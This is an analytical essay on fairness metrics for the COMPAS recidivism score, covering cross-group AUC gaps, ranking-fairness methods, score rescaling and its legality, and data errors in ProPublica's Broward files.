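Chouldechova's identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues hold for any distribution of scores, but neither proves that a cross-group gap must exist.

A score can be calibrated and have no gap between its cross-group AUCs even when base rates differ. Suppose a tool predicts perfectly in group A, giving 100% to everyone who will reoffend and 0% to everyone who won't. In group B, where 40% reoffend, it gives everyone 40%. Every recidivist in each group then outranks every non-recidivist in the other, so both cross-group AUCs are 1 and the gap is zero, whatever A's base rate. But the tool's AUC within group B is 0.5, because everyone there gets the same score.

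This example works because the evidence is much better in one group than in the other. Suppose instead that the evidence is equally good in both, meaning that likelihood ratios have the same distribution among recidivists in each group, and the same distribution among non-recidivists in each group. The direction of the gap then no longer depends on assuming bell curves, because calibration adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in the group with the higher base rate. This can only help that group's recidivists outrank the other group's non-recidivists, and can only make it harder for the other group's recidivists to outrank that group's non-recidivists.

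The size of the gap still depends on the shape of the distributions. The figures of 0.84 and 0.50 also don't account for ties on a ten-point scale, and they rely on the recorded base rates being correct. The model therefore can't show that COMPAS should have had a gap of exactly 0.34, or why the actual gap differs from that by 0.07.

### Is a cross-group gap evidence of bias?

Kallus and Zhou warn that calling a gap unfair assumes "equipoise" between groups with different base rates. In this caveat about how to interpret a gap, they do not mention that unequal base rates can produce a gap even when the score is calibrated and the evidence is equally good for both groups. A reader could accept the caveat and still take the gap of 0.21 as a sign that something was wrong with the model.

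A defender of the measure can answer that explaining why a burden falls more on one group doesn't settle whether it is fair. A Black defendant who never reoffends, but is supervised more closely because of his high rank, is no better off if base rates explain the gap. This is a good reason to report the gap, but it doesn't show that the score overstates anyone's risk.

Another defence is that comparing only within-group AUCs would be worse. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) makes this point about medical models, and counts differences in the cross-group measures as violations of a form of fairness. The criticism of within-group AUCs is sound, as Northpointe's claim of accuracy equity illustrates. But when a disease is more common in one group, a calibrated model may violate the cross-group standard because it reflects that difference,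 and changing the model to meet the standard could make its risk estimates worse.

The results for women illustrate this danger. Someone who judged COMPAS only by its cross-group gap would have a reason to leave women's scores too high, because correcting them would create one. Hellman takes the opposing view, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. She argues that removing sex from an algorithm would harm women and so compound injustice, because most gender-based injustice has been against them.

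A defender could reply that scores don't need to be calibrated to be fair. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* supports this with a hiring example like Lippert-Rasmussen's. If past sexist discrimination has left men more likely than women to be qualified for certain jobs, an employer's judgement that someone is qualified may be right more often for men. Many people would still see no unfairness that calls for recalibrating the process.

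Recalibration would affect women differently in the hiring case and in COMPAS, which weakens the analogy between them. In hiring, it would make it harder for women to be judged qualified, adding to the harm from past discrimination. In COMPAS, it would lower women's risk scores and could spare some of them detention. People who oppose recalibration in hiring because it would hurt women could consistently support it in COMPAS.

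A defender's strongest answer is to question the base rates themselves. In a *Yale Law Journal* article, Mayson considers differences in law enforcement and differences in how often people commit crimes as possible sources of racial disparity in crime data. The bell-curve model can't separate the two because it uses recorded charges. If Black and white defendants in fact reoffended at the same rate, and the evidence were equally good for both, a score calibrated to actual offending would have no cross-group gap in the model. Base rates could then no longer excuse the gap, because the difference in those rates would come from policing and prosecution.

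## Other ranking measures and attempts to equalise them

The cross-group gap is the difference between two areas, each averaged over every cut-off. Some other ranking measures compare whole curves, and others cover only the top of the list. Several teams have tried to close gaps between groups by changing the scores. This lowers ranking accuracy only slightly, but the same score can then correspond to quite different risks in different groups.

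### The area between ROC curves

Two groups' ROC curves can cross and still have equal areas under them. In 2019, Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed measuring the area between the curves instead, so that a higher curve for one group at some cut-offs can't cancel a higher curve for the other group elsewhere. They were evaluating models that make predictions about students.

Becker and colleagues calculated this area for the COMPAS decile scores of Black and white defendants and got 0.016, which could be due to chance (p = 0.31). The two curves cross, with one group's curve higher for 54% of the area and the other's for 46%, so the AUCs must differ by only about 0.001, as Northpointe had reported. The unsmoothed decile scores show no large racial difference, so Northpointe's smoothing did not hide one.

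The area between the two cross-group curves is 0.273. The curves never cross, so this area equals the cross-group gap. It agrees with the 0.27 calculated from Northpointe's published rates.

### Pairwise measures

In the same year, Beutel and colleagues proposed pairwise measures for recommendation systems, and Borkan and colleagues did so for text classifiers. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon show in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* that most of these measures are within-group, cross-group or balanced AUCs.

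One of Borkan and colleagues' measures instead compares people who had the same outcome. It asks how often a random recidivist from one group outranks a random recidivist from the other, with ties counted as half. The answer should be 50% if the score treats the groups alike. The same comparison works for non-recidivists. With only two score levels, above and below ProPublica's cut-off, the Broward tables give these results:

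| | Among recidivists | Among non-recidivists |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant outranks white defendant | 60% | 61% |
| Man outranks woman | 51% | 50% |

At a single cut-off, each figure in the table is 50% plus half the difference in error rates, so the table only restates ProPublica's finding on a different scale. It is still useful because it separates recidivists from non-recidivists. The cross-group gap merges them, so a disadvantage among recidivists can offset an advantage among non-recidivists.

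### Distances between score distributions

Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, who work at the German credit agency SCHUFA, wanted measures that apply to a whole score instead of one decision. Their method compares two groups at every cut-off, for example on their false positive rates, and averages the absolute differences.

For error rates, this average is a Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each group's scores were a pile of earth spread along the scale, it would be the smallest average distance the earth would have to move to turn one pile into the other.

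The result depends on how much weight each cut-off gets. One version weights all parts of the scale equally. The standardised version weights each score by the number of people who have it, which amounts to measuring distance in ranks, so stretching the scale does not change the result. Becker and colleagues point out that without this standardisation, a developer could make a score look fairer by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are similar and shrinking the parts where they differ.

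Their paper reverses the COMPAS scores so that a high score is good news. Translated back, the standardised results for Black and white defendants are:

| | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in false positive rates | 0.161 | below 0.01 |
| Average gap in true positive rates | 0.154 | below 0.01 |
| Average gap in reoffending rates at the same score | 0.034 | 0.30 |
| Area between within-group ROC curves | 0.016 | 0.31 |
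| Area between cross-group ROC curves | 0.273 | below 0.01 |

The false positive rates differ by 16 percentage points on average across all cut-offs, compared with 21 points at the cut-off ProPublica chose. Black defendants have the higher rate at every cut-off.

With equal weights, the two error-rate distances are 0.152 and 0.163. Because Black defendants score higher throughout, multiplying these distances by nine, the length of the 1-to-10 scale, gives the differences in average score. Black non-recidivists average about 1.4 points higher than white non-recidivists, and Black recidivists about 1.5 points higher than white recidivists. The balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues require both differences to be zero.

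The p-values come from permutation tests. The researchers shuffled the race labels among the defendants 1,000 times and recalculated each measure each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produced a result at least as large as the real one. This test is necessary because an average of absolute differences will be above zero even if two groups differ only by chance.

The calibration result of 0.034 is well within the range that shuffling produces. Becker and colleagues say this small difference mostly favours Black defendants, which is consistent with Flores and colleagues' finding that they reoffended at slightly higher rates at each risk label.

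These results are almost certainly for general recidivism, although the paper says that the score predicts *violent* recidivism within two years. The paper links to ProPublica's general two-year file and gives that file's size, 7,214 people.

Becker and colleagues did not compare women with men on COMPAS, but Downey's tables suggest what they would have found. The error rates of women and men differ by two percentage points or less at ProPublica's cut-off, so the error-rate distances are probably small. But at a given score, men's odds of a new charge are about 1.6 times women's, which implies a difference in reoffending rates of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points over most of the scale. That would be at least twice the figure of 0.034 for race.

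They did examine sex in two other datasets. For a model of German loan applicants, removing sex from the inputs turned a disadvantage for creditworthy women into a smaller advantage, and the distance between them and creditworthy men fell from 0.083 to 0.048.

### How a gap of zero can hide unequal errors

If the scores of Black and white recidivists had the same distribution, and so did those of Black and white non-recidivists, swapping the groups could not change any ROC curve. Equal error rates at every cut-off therefore guarantee that all the ROC-type gaps are zero. Becker and colleagues prove this, and also that the reverse is false. A small invented example shows the problem for AUCs:

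| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of people who reoffend | 8, 8, 5 and 3 | 8, 8, 5 and 3 |
| Scores of people who do not | 4 and 4 | 2 and 6 |
| Within-group AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUC over the other group's non-recidivists | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate, counting 5 and above | 0% | 50% |

All four AUCs are equal, but a court that detains everyone with a score of 5 or more would hold half of group B's non-recidivists and none of group A's. The AUCs are equal because a non-recidivist with a 6 is more likely to be misranked than one with a 4, while one with a 2 is less likely to be, and these differences cancel out.

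The area between the curves would reveal this difference, but it can miss others. Suppose every recidivist in both groups scores 8, while A's non-recidivists all score 1 and B's all score 4. Every ROC curve is then perfect, within and across groups, but a cut-off of 3 would still flag all of B's non-recidivists and none of A's. Becker and colleagues produced a milder version with simulated data, in which two groups' scores diverged but neither ROC measure detected it.

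This worry is only theoretical for COMPAS and race, because the cross-group gap and the error-rate distances are both large. It matters more for a developer who has closed a gap and wants to claim that the errors are now equal.

### Who is at the top of the list

If a programme has room for a fixed number of people, only the top of the ranking affects who gets in. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed measures for this situation. Their main one compares a group's share of the first 10 people with its share of everyone on the list, then does the same for the first 20, the first 30 and so on:

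*rND = (1 / Z) × sum over i = 10, 20, 30, … of |share of first i − share of everyone| / log₂ i*

Dividing by log₂ *i* gives early positions more weight. Dividing by *Z*, the largest possible value for a list of that size, makes the result run from 0 to 1. A second measure, rKL, replaces the simple difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are.

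They applied both to ProPublica's data:

| Ranking by | Race: rND | Race: rKL | Sex: rND |
|---|---|---|---|
| General recidivism score | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Violent recidivism score | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Number of prior arrests | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

For sex, rKL was between 0.01 and 0.02 in all three rankings. By both measures, the COMPAS rankings are much further from proportional representation by race than by sex, and further than a ranking by prior arrests alone.

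For COMPAS, rND is closer to a measure of the whole ranking than of its top, even though it gives the top more weight. ProPublica's list has about 7,000 people, which means about 700 comparisons, and those within the first 100 positions carry only about 3% of the total weight. Many defendants also share the same score, so the order of the first few dozen depends on how a program breaks ties.

*FA*IR* (2017) describes a method for correcting the top of a list. Its example is a ranking of the people least likely to reoffend, whom officials might consider for a pardon or a shorter sentence. Black defendants were 51% of the roughly 18,000 people in the pool but 25% of the 1,000 with the lowest risk. Women were 19% of the pool and 28% of those 1,000.

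The algorithm sets a minimum number of people from a protected group who must appear by each position in the ranking. It calculates each minimum from the probability of getting so few people from the group if every place were decided by a coin weighted to the target share. With a target of 50%, the first 10 people must include at least one Black defendant, the first 100 at least 38 and the first 1,000 about 463. At each step, the algorithm takes the best-scoring person available unless the group is about to fall below its minimum.

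*FA\*IR* raised the Black share of the list from 25% to 46%. An older method by Feldman and colleagues gives each person in the protected group the score of someone at the same percentile in the other group, and it raised the share to 51%. The largest drop for any one person was 319 places under *FA\*IR* and 393 under the older method.

The experiments on sex better show what happens when a method ignores outcomes. With women as the protected group and a target of 20%, *FA\*IR* changed almost nothing, since women already had 28% of the places. The Feldman method matched women's scores to men's and cut women's share to 19%. About 90 women lost places on a list of low-risk people, although women reoffend less often than men with the same score. In another run, with men as the protected group, *FA\*IR* raised men's share from 73% to 77%, again at women's expense.

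Both top-of-list measures are independence measures, since they compare shares of the list with shares of the population. They can't show whether women have too many or too few places given their risk. An official who wanted the 1,000 safest people would probably need to add women to the list.

Another approach changes the scoring formula instead of the finished list. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes*, built a system for rankings based on a weighted sum of attributes. A user proposes weights, and the system checks the resulting ranking against a fairness rule and, if it fails, suggests the smallest change to the weights that would satisfy the rule. Two newer papers, *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) and *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026), look for fair ways to select the top *k* people, and both cite ProPublica's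 COMPAS data.

### Rescaling one group's scores

The cross-group gap depends on how two groups' scores line up, so a developer can close it by rescaling one group. Kallus and Zhou tried this on the recidivism model they had trained on the Broward records. They passed the scores of the group they call Black through this function:

*new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(αx − 2))*

Here *x* is the predicted chance of *not* reoffending. They searched for the value of α that made the two cross-group AUCs most similar, which was 4.70. The function keeps everyone in the group in the same order, so the within-group AUC doesn't change.

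Rescaling changed the cross-group AUCs from 0.604 and 0.813 to 0.716 and 0.724, nearly closing the gap between them. The overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730.

Kallus and Zhou also prove that a simpler repair, giving the two groups' non-recidivists the same distribution of scores, leaves a cross-group gap equal to the difference between the within-group AUCs. That gap would be about 0.04 for their model and almost zero for the COMPAS scores.

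*Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) presents xOrder, a method that searches more widely. It keeps the order within each group and looks for the way of merging the two lists that best balances a high overall AUC against a small cross-group gap. In an example with nine people, two different merges both reduce the gap from 0.75 to zero, but one has an overall AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

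The paper applies xOrder to recidivism data by race and by three age groups. With three or more groups, it may be unclear whose scores to rescale, because there may be no lowest-ranked group. Members of group A can tend to outrank those of B, who tend to outrank those of C, who tend to outrank those of A.

### Training a score under constraints

A developer can also build the fairness condition into a new model. Vogel and colleagues trained small neural networks on about 7,500 people in the COMPAS data and tested the networks on another 1,900, comparing Black defendants with everyone else. They trained one network only for a high AUC. They trained a second to also rank recidivists above Black non-recidivists as often as above other non-recidivists, which is one of the balanced conditions.

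They doubted that this would be enough, because equal areas guarantee only that two curves meet somewhere. In their example, a bank's score satisfies an AUC condition for two groups of creditworthy borrowers. If the bank lends only to people who score above 0.85, it rejects 30% of the creditworthy borrowers in one group and 60% in the other. The rejection rates are equal only at a cut-off of 0.72, where the bank may be accepting too many bad loans.

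Their alternative is to constrain the curves at chosen points. For a third network, they took the cut-offs that flag one eighth and one quarter of non-recidivists among the other defendants, and penalised the network if those cut-offs flagged a different share of Black non-recidivists. They did the same for recidivists. Keeping the curves close at a few points also keeps them close in between, as long as the scores have no sudden jumps.

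| Training condition | Overall AUC | Balanced AUC gap | Difference in false positive rates at 12.5% | Difference at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.20 | 26 points | 32 points |
| Equal AUCs | 0.71 | 0.00 | 6 points | 3 points |
| Matching points on the curves | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1 point | 2 points |

Without constraints, a cut-off that flags 12.5% of non-Black non-recidivists flags about 39% of Black non-recidivists. The AUC condition removes most of this difference, though Black non-recidivists are still wrongly flagged slightly more often at the highest scores, where a court would probably set its cut-off. Constraining the points removes nearly all of the difference but leaves a small gap in the AUCs. The theoretical weakness of equal AUCs therefore mattered only a little for COMPAS.

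### Two methods from 2025

*FairPOT* adjusts the scores of only a chosen share of the disadvantaged group, starting with the highest scorers, to match those of similarly ranked people in the other group. A developer can vary the share to trade accuracy against fairness. Another version considers only the top of the ranking, such as the 10% with the highest scores, which addresses the criticism that AUC gives too much weight to people no programme would reach.

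The paper tests this on COMPAS data by sex, using a newly trained model. It calls women the disadvantaged group, on the grounds that they are underrepresented and may face unfair treatment. But a high score here predicts reoffending. Women reoffend less often than men, so a reasonably accurate model will usually give them lower scores, and moving those scores towards men's would raise them. If a court used the adjusted scores to decide whom to detain, the method would harm the women it is meant to help. The method makes more sense for the paper's autism data, where a high score may lead to a diagnosis that girls would otherwise miss.

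*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) addresses errors in the group labels. Its method constrains every within-group and cross-group AUC to stay close to the overall AUC during training. COMPAS would not meet this constraint for race, since its AUCs range from about 0.55 to 0.82, compared with 0.70 overall. Unreliable labels are a realistic concern for Broward, where the only record of race is the sheriff's classification.

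### The cost in calibration

Most of these studies use the loss of AUC to measure how much repair worsens the scores, and for recidivism data that loss is only 0.01 or 0.02. AUC is the wrong measure for this, because it can stay almost the same when the meaning of a score changes a lot.

With α at 4.70, Kallus and Zhou's rescaling function lowers a Black defendant's predicted risk from 30% to 22%, from 50% to 41%, or from 70% to 64%. Kallus and Zhou had found their original score well calibrated for both groups, so after rescaling, a prediction of 41% could mean a risk of 41% for a white defendant or 50% for a Black defendant.

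If COMPAS were adjusted so that Black and white defendants with the same outcome had the same distribution of scores, the same score would correspond to different risks for the two groups, much as it now does for men and women. Black defendants' odds of a new charge would be about 1.6 times those of white defendants with the same score. At a score where half of white defendants reoffended, about 62% of Black defendants would.

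Kallus and Zhou offer their repair only to show how much distortion equal cross-group AUCs would require. Becker and colleagues warn that removing one kind of disparity often shifts the disparity to another kind. *Beyond Incompatibility* takes this as given and proposes a compromise between the conflicting criteria. Its method, FAIM, computes new scores from the actual decile scores, the outcomes and the defendants' groups. The paper applies it separately by sex, race and age.

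Biased arrest records could justify lowering Black defendants' scores. But an algorithm designed to reduce the gap to zero will make the same correction whether the records exaggerate the difference in offending greatly or not at all.

### Whether group-specific rescaling is lawful

To rescale COMPAS scores by race, an agency must use each defendant's race to change their score. US courts apply their strictest review to government decisions that classify people by race, so this adjustment would be hard to defend in court.

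Employment law is more explicit. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* cites, the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than Black ones. Neither the Act nor the ruling governs risk scores in criminal courts, but both suggest that good intentions wouldn't be enough to justify adjusting those scores by race or sex.

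Training under constraints is less direct. A network like those of Vogel and colleagues can use race during training and then score new defendants without it, so two people with identical answers get the same score. A challenger could still argue that the designers chose the formula for its racial effects, and *Ricci* gives that argument some support.

Northpointe already rescales scores by sex through separate norm groups. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of gender but did not rule on equal protection. The law is more open to adjustments by sex than by race, which is awkward for anyone who wants to repair COMPAS. The cross-group gap is large for race but close to zero for sex, where the useful correction would widen it.

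## How faults in the data change the measured disparities

Most of the Broward figures come from ProPublica's files, which contain a mistake that neither side noticed in 2016. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described it in 2019 in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The mistake makes defendants look much more likely to reoffend than they were, but it hardly changes the racial gap in error rates.

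### Recidivists who should not be in the data

ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so they can show that a person went two years without a new charge only if COMPAS scored that person by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied this cut-off date to non-recidivists but not to recidivists. If two men were scored in September 2014 and only one was charged again, that December, ProPublica kept him and dropped the other.

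As a result, the larger sample of 7,214 includes 998 people scored after the cut-off date, all of them recidivists. Removing them leaves 6,216 people and lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein checked the lower rate against the fuller file of 10,331 people, using a survival method that allows for short follow-up, and got 34%.

The correction removes only the extra recidivists, so it can't change the false positive rate, which is calculated from non-recidivists. It could change the false negative rate and the AUC if the extra recidivists scored differently from the other recidivists, but 62% of them scored above ProPublica's cut-off, compared with 63% of the others. The ROC curves before and after the correction are almost identical.

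Predictive values do change, because they depend on how many recidivists there are for each non-recidivist. The correction multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 0.69 overall, and by roughly the same factor at each score. If 60% of the people with some score reoffended in ProPublica's file, the corrected figure would be about 51%. Barenstein's results by race show the same pattern:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
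|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. Northpointe's claim of predictive parity is a little weaker, because the gap in positive predictive values grows from four percentage points to six. The gap grows because the correction removes a third of the white recidivists but only 29% of the Black ones. The six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), and it means a score above the cut-off slightly understates the recorded risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

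One of ProPublica's secondary arguments was that COMPAS flagged too few white defendants, because it rated 35% of them higher risk but 39% reoffended. The corrected data do not support this argument, since COMPAS rated 32% of white defendants higher risk and 30% reoffended.

The result for women should change little. If the extra recidivists were spread evenly between the sexes, removing them would lower the positive predictive value from 51% to about 42% for women and from 64% to about 55% for men. The gap would still be about 12 points, but most women above the cut-off would now be people who did not reoffend.

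The violent recidivism data have the same fault, and a smaller file of 4,743 people has another. ProPublica removed from the smaller file everyone whose only new charge was non-violent, though they should count as non-recidivists for violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* used this file in 2026 and reports a base rate of 17.3%, against 11.4% in ProPublica's larger violent sample. This second fault can affect error rates and AUC too. People with new non-violent charges probably score higher than people with no new charges, so removing them makes the remaining non-recidivists easier to tell from violent recidivists. Hamilton's violent sample of 4,020 people appears to be a trimmed version of the same file. If so, the violent reoffending rates she found for women and men labeled High are both overstated.

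### Offences that never led to a charge

Even with corrected dates, the data record charges rather than offences. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how much this could affect the measured racial disparities. They call people who reoffended without being caught "hidden recidivists", and they assume for simplicity that no arrest is false and that only white defendants include hidden recidivists. The hidden share can also be read as the extra share among white defendants compared with Black defendants, which makes the second assumption more plausible.

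The researchers first tested whether Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate at each of the ten scores, and found no significant difference (p = 0.49). They then searched for the smallest number of hidden recidivists that would change this result. Twenty, less than 1% of the white defendants, were enough if they all had a score of 8. When the researchers allowed at most 10% of the true recidivists at any score to be hidden, the number rose to 30.

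These are worst cases, and failing a significance test at one or two scores doesn't mean the scores are badly calibrated overall. But if hidden recidivists made up about 7% of white defendants, COMPAS would fail a regression test of calibration however they were distributed. The true white reoffending rate would then be about 46% instead of 39%, and the records would be missing about 15% of white recidivists but no Black ones. A given score would overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

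Counting hidden reoffending by white defendants could not shrink both racial gaps in error rates. Their false positive rate would rise above the recorded 23% only if fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists had scored above the cut-off. Their false negative rate would fall below the recorded 48% only if more than 52% of the hidden recidivists had scored above it. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one gap must stay the same or grow.

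Fogliato and colleagues also considered what would happen if white defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants, which requires 12% of white defendants to be hidden recidivists. Most ways of distributing these hidden recidivists across the scores made the disparities larger. For example, if they scored like the white recidivists in the records, the false positive rate for white defendants would fall to about 16%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and the positive predictive value for white defendants would rise to 77%, compared with 63%. The racial gap in false positive rates would then be wider than the one ProPublica reported, even though the base rates would be equal. Unequal base rates, which are sometimes used to explain unequal error rates, could not explain that gap.

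Hidden recidivism also makes the AUC less certain. The recorded AUC is about 0.69 for both races. If 5% of white defendants are hidden recidivists, the true AUC for white defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76, and if 12% are, from 0.51 to 0.84. The AUC would be lowest if the hidden recidivists were the lowest-scoring white defendants without a new charge, and highest if they were the highest-scoring. If 12% were hidden recidivists and scored like recorded recidivists, the AUC would be about 0.74. COMPAS would then rank white defendants somewhat more accurately than Black defendants, contrary to Northpointe's claim of accuracy equity.

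How much offending goes unrecorded probably depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence they cite suggests that unequal enforcement matters less. But *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a later study in which the chance of arrest for a violent offence still varied with race.

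Unequal policing also affects the information that goes into a score. Bao and colleagues quote Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that from a Black man's three past arrests she could infer only that he had been living in the city, because police arrested Black men there "all the time for trivial things". She saw the same record as a bad sign for a white man. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives a numerical example with ten risk factors and two groups that both reoffend at a rate of 3%. More than half of the people flagged in the less-policed group reoffend, compared with 11% in the other group, because heavier policing has given the same risk factors to more of that group's members who do not reoffend.

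### Could hidden offences explain the result for women?

The error tables in Downey's notebook for Elements of Data Science allow the same reasoning for sex. For women's predictive values to match men's, about 72 women above the cut-off and 70 below it would have to be hidden recidivists. That is about 10% of all the women, or 22% of the women who reoffended. Women would then have a lower false positive rate than men (29% against 32%) and a higher false negative rate (41% against 37%), so the errors would slightly favour women.

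Twenty hidden recidivists could overturn the finding that the scores are calibrated by race, but they would raise women's positive predictive value from 51% to at most 55%. The finding that the scores overstate women's risk is therefore harder to overturn, though not impossible.

The 2009 group in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* provides a partial check. Men labeled Medium were more than twice as likely as women with that label to be arrested again within a year. If these men and women actually reoffended at the same rate, police would have to be arresting reoffending women less than half as often as reoffending men. The comparison includes only about 100 women, but even at the top of the margin of error, police would have to be arresting reoffending women only about two thirds as often. The study also avoids ProPublica's dating mistake. Its count of recidivists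 falls from 1,059 at six months to 746 at twelve, which shows that the researchers dropped recidivists as well as non-recidivists when the follow-up was too short.

### Wrong matches, time in custody and norm groups

Larson and colleagues estimated that 3.75% of their matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. If these errors are random, they make recidivists and non-recidivists look slightly more alike, and the true AUC would be higher than the measured one by less than 0.01. Errors that affect one group more could distort the results more. For example, the reporters matched people partly by surname, so they may have missed new charges against women who changed their names. But with an overall error rate near 4%, they are unlikely to have missed 22% of the women who reoffended.

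Time in custody matters because a person in jail has less opportunity to commit a new offence. ProPublica required non-recidivists to have spent two years outside jail or prison. It did not exclude recidivists who committed their new offence in custody, but Barenstein found that these were fewer than 2% of recidivists. Bao and colleagues raise a separate concern that the data cover a restricted range of scores. If courts detained many high-scoring people, the sample would include too few of them, and the measured AUC could be lower than the AUC for everyone COMPAS scored.

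*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses survival analysis to account for time in custody and short follow-up, as ProPublica did with its Cox model. It compares how long Black and white defendants in the same risk category go before a new arrest, and interprets any remaining racial difference as a sign that something besides the score affects reoffending.

The score can also affect the outcome. In 2010, Broward's pretrial staff combined the three COMPAS scores into one and recommended electronic monitoring for people with a combined score of 8 to 10, while people with a score of 5 or lower reported in person every other month. Closer supervision might prevent some offences and reveal others. Either effect would change predictive values, error rates and AUC, and the files don't show which was larger.

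The norm groups Broward used are also unknown. If it ranked women only against women, converting raw scores to deciles could have raised all their scores. That would affect error rates, calibration and the cross-group AUCs but leave the AUC among women almost unchanged. It would change the explanation for the measured disparities without making them wrong, since courts saw the decile scores. A researcher could check for this in the raw scores ProPublica released by looking for women and men with the same raw score but different deciles.

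### Age, missing inputs and suspicious scores

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out how COMPAS calculates its raw scores. ProPublica's data, supplemented with probation records, gave them all four inputs to the criminal involvement scale and eight of the nine on history of violence. They had none of the twelve inputs on work and education or the ten on substance abuse.

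Northpointe's published formula subtracts a fixed amount for each year of age. If that were exact, the lowest raw score at each age would fall along a straight line, provided that most ages included someone with a first arrest and no other risk factors. The actual line flattens with age. On the general scale, the lowest score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to age 50 and by 0.021 after that. The violent scale bends more sharply, falling by 0.205 a year up to about age 22 and by 0.070 a year for the next thirteen years.

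ProPublica's regression, the source of the claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, grouped defendants into three age bands. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the regression was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. That misdescribes it, but the bands are wide enough to cause a similar problem. By the estimated curve, a 26-year-old's general score is about 0.74 higher than that of an otherwise identical 44-year-old in the same band, a difference of more than three deciles in the middle of the scale. If Black defendants within a band tend to be younger than white defendants, some of the effect of age will be counted as an effect of race.

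The researchers then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the remainder of each score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their linear model only from 0.572 to 0.562, and they inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. This small reduction is weaker evidence than it looks, because for two groups of about equal size it corresponds to an average difference of roughly 0.2 in raw score, a whole decile in the middle of the scale. The missing answers about work, education and drugs might account for that difference.

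They also showed that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's error-rate standard. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests what the decile score predicts besides rearrest. The score's AUC for identifying defendants under 25, or Black defendants, is only slightly lower than its AUC for identifying people who were arrested again. The result for youth is unsurprising, since age is an input. The score could predict race without using it as an input, because many legitimate predictors could be correlated with race.

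Some scores look wrong. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious records and very low scores, including a man with a history of cocaine trafficking and felony battery who scored 1. According to Northpointe's guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, so a good job or a stable home could not have offset such a record. The researchers suspect missing or mistyped information. With 137 answers on a form, an error rate of 1% would produce more than one mistake per person on average. They also mention Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole and then discovered an error on his COMPAS form. He could not show that the error had changed his score because the formula was secret.

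Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the criminal records they used might be flawed, or that Broward's staff might have counted prior offences differently. The vendor's reply supports the second possibility. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, writing for the company, said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the general score.

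Jackson and Mendoza responded to the criticism about age by saying that the guide's formula was "a clearly informal description" for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues replied that the guide contains an equation. The company did not deny that the effect of age is nonlinear, and outsiders who relied on the guide had no way to know this.

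Equivant has a better case about the number of inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it objected to an article that described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, because most of those items measure needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent scale uses at most 26 of the items, but ask why agencies should collect the rest.

Missing inputs limit how well researchers can explain a person's score. They don't affect error rates, predictive values or AUCs, which require only the score and the outcome. Mistyped answers, however, make the scores themselves less accurate, and the measured error rates already reflect this.

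### Other places and later years

A second group of defendants from 2009 gave similar results by race and sex, but it also came from Broward County. There is little evidence from other places, and much of it does not address the disparities found in Broward.

*The LSI-R and the COMPAS* (Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2008) tested the two tools on 975 men, a substantial proportion of them from ethnic minorities. Because the sample included no women, the study can't show whether COMPAS scores overstate women's risk. Outside Broward, the evidence that risk scores do so comes from other tools, including the one for young offenders in *Comparing meters to yards*.

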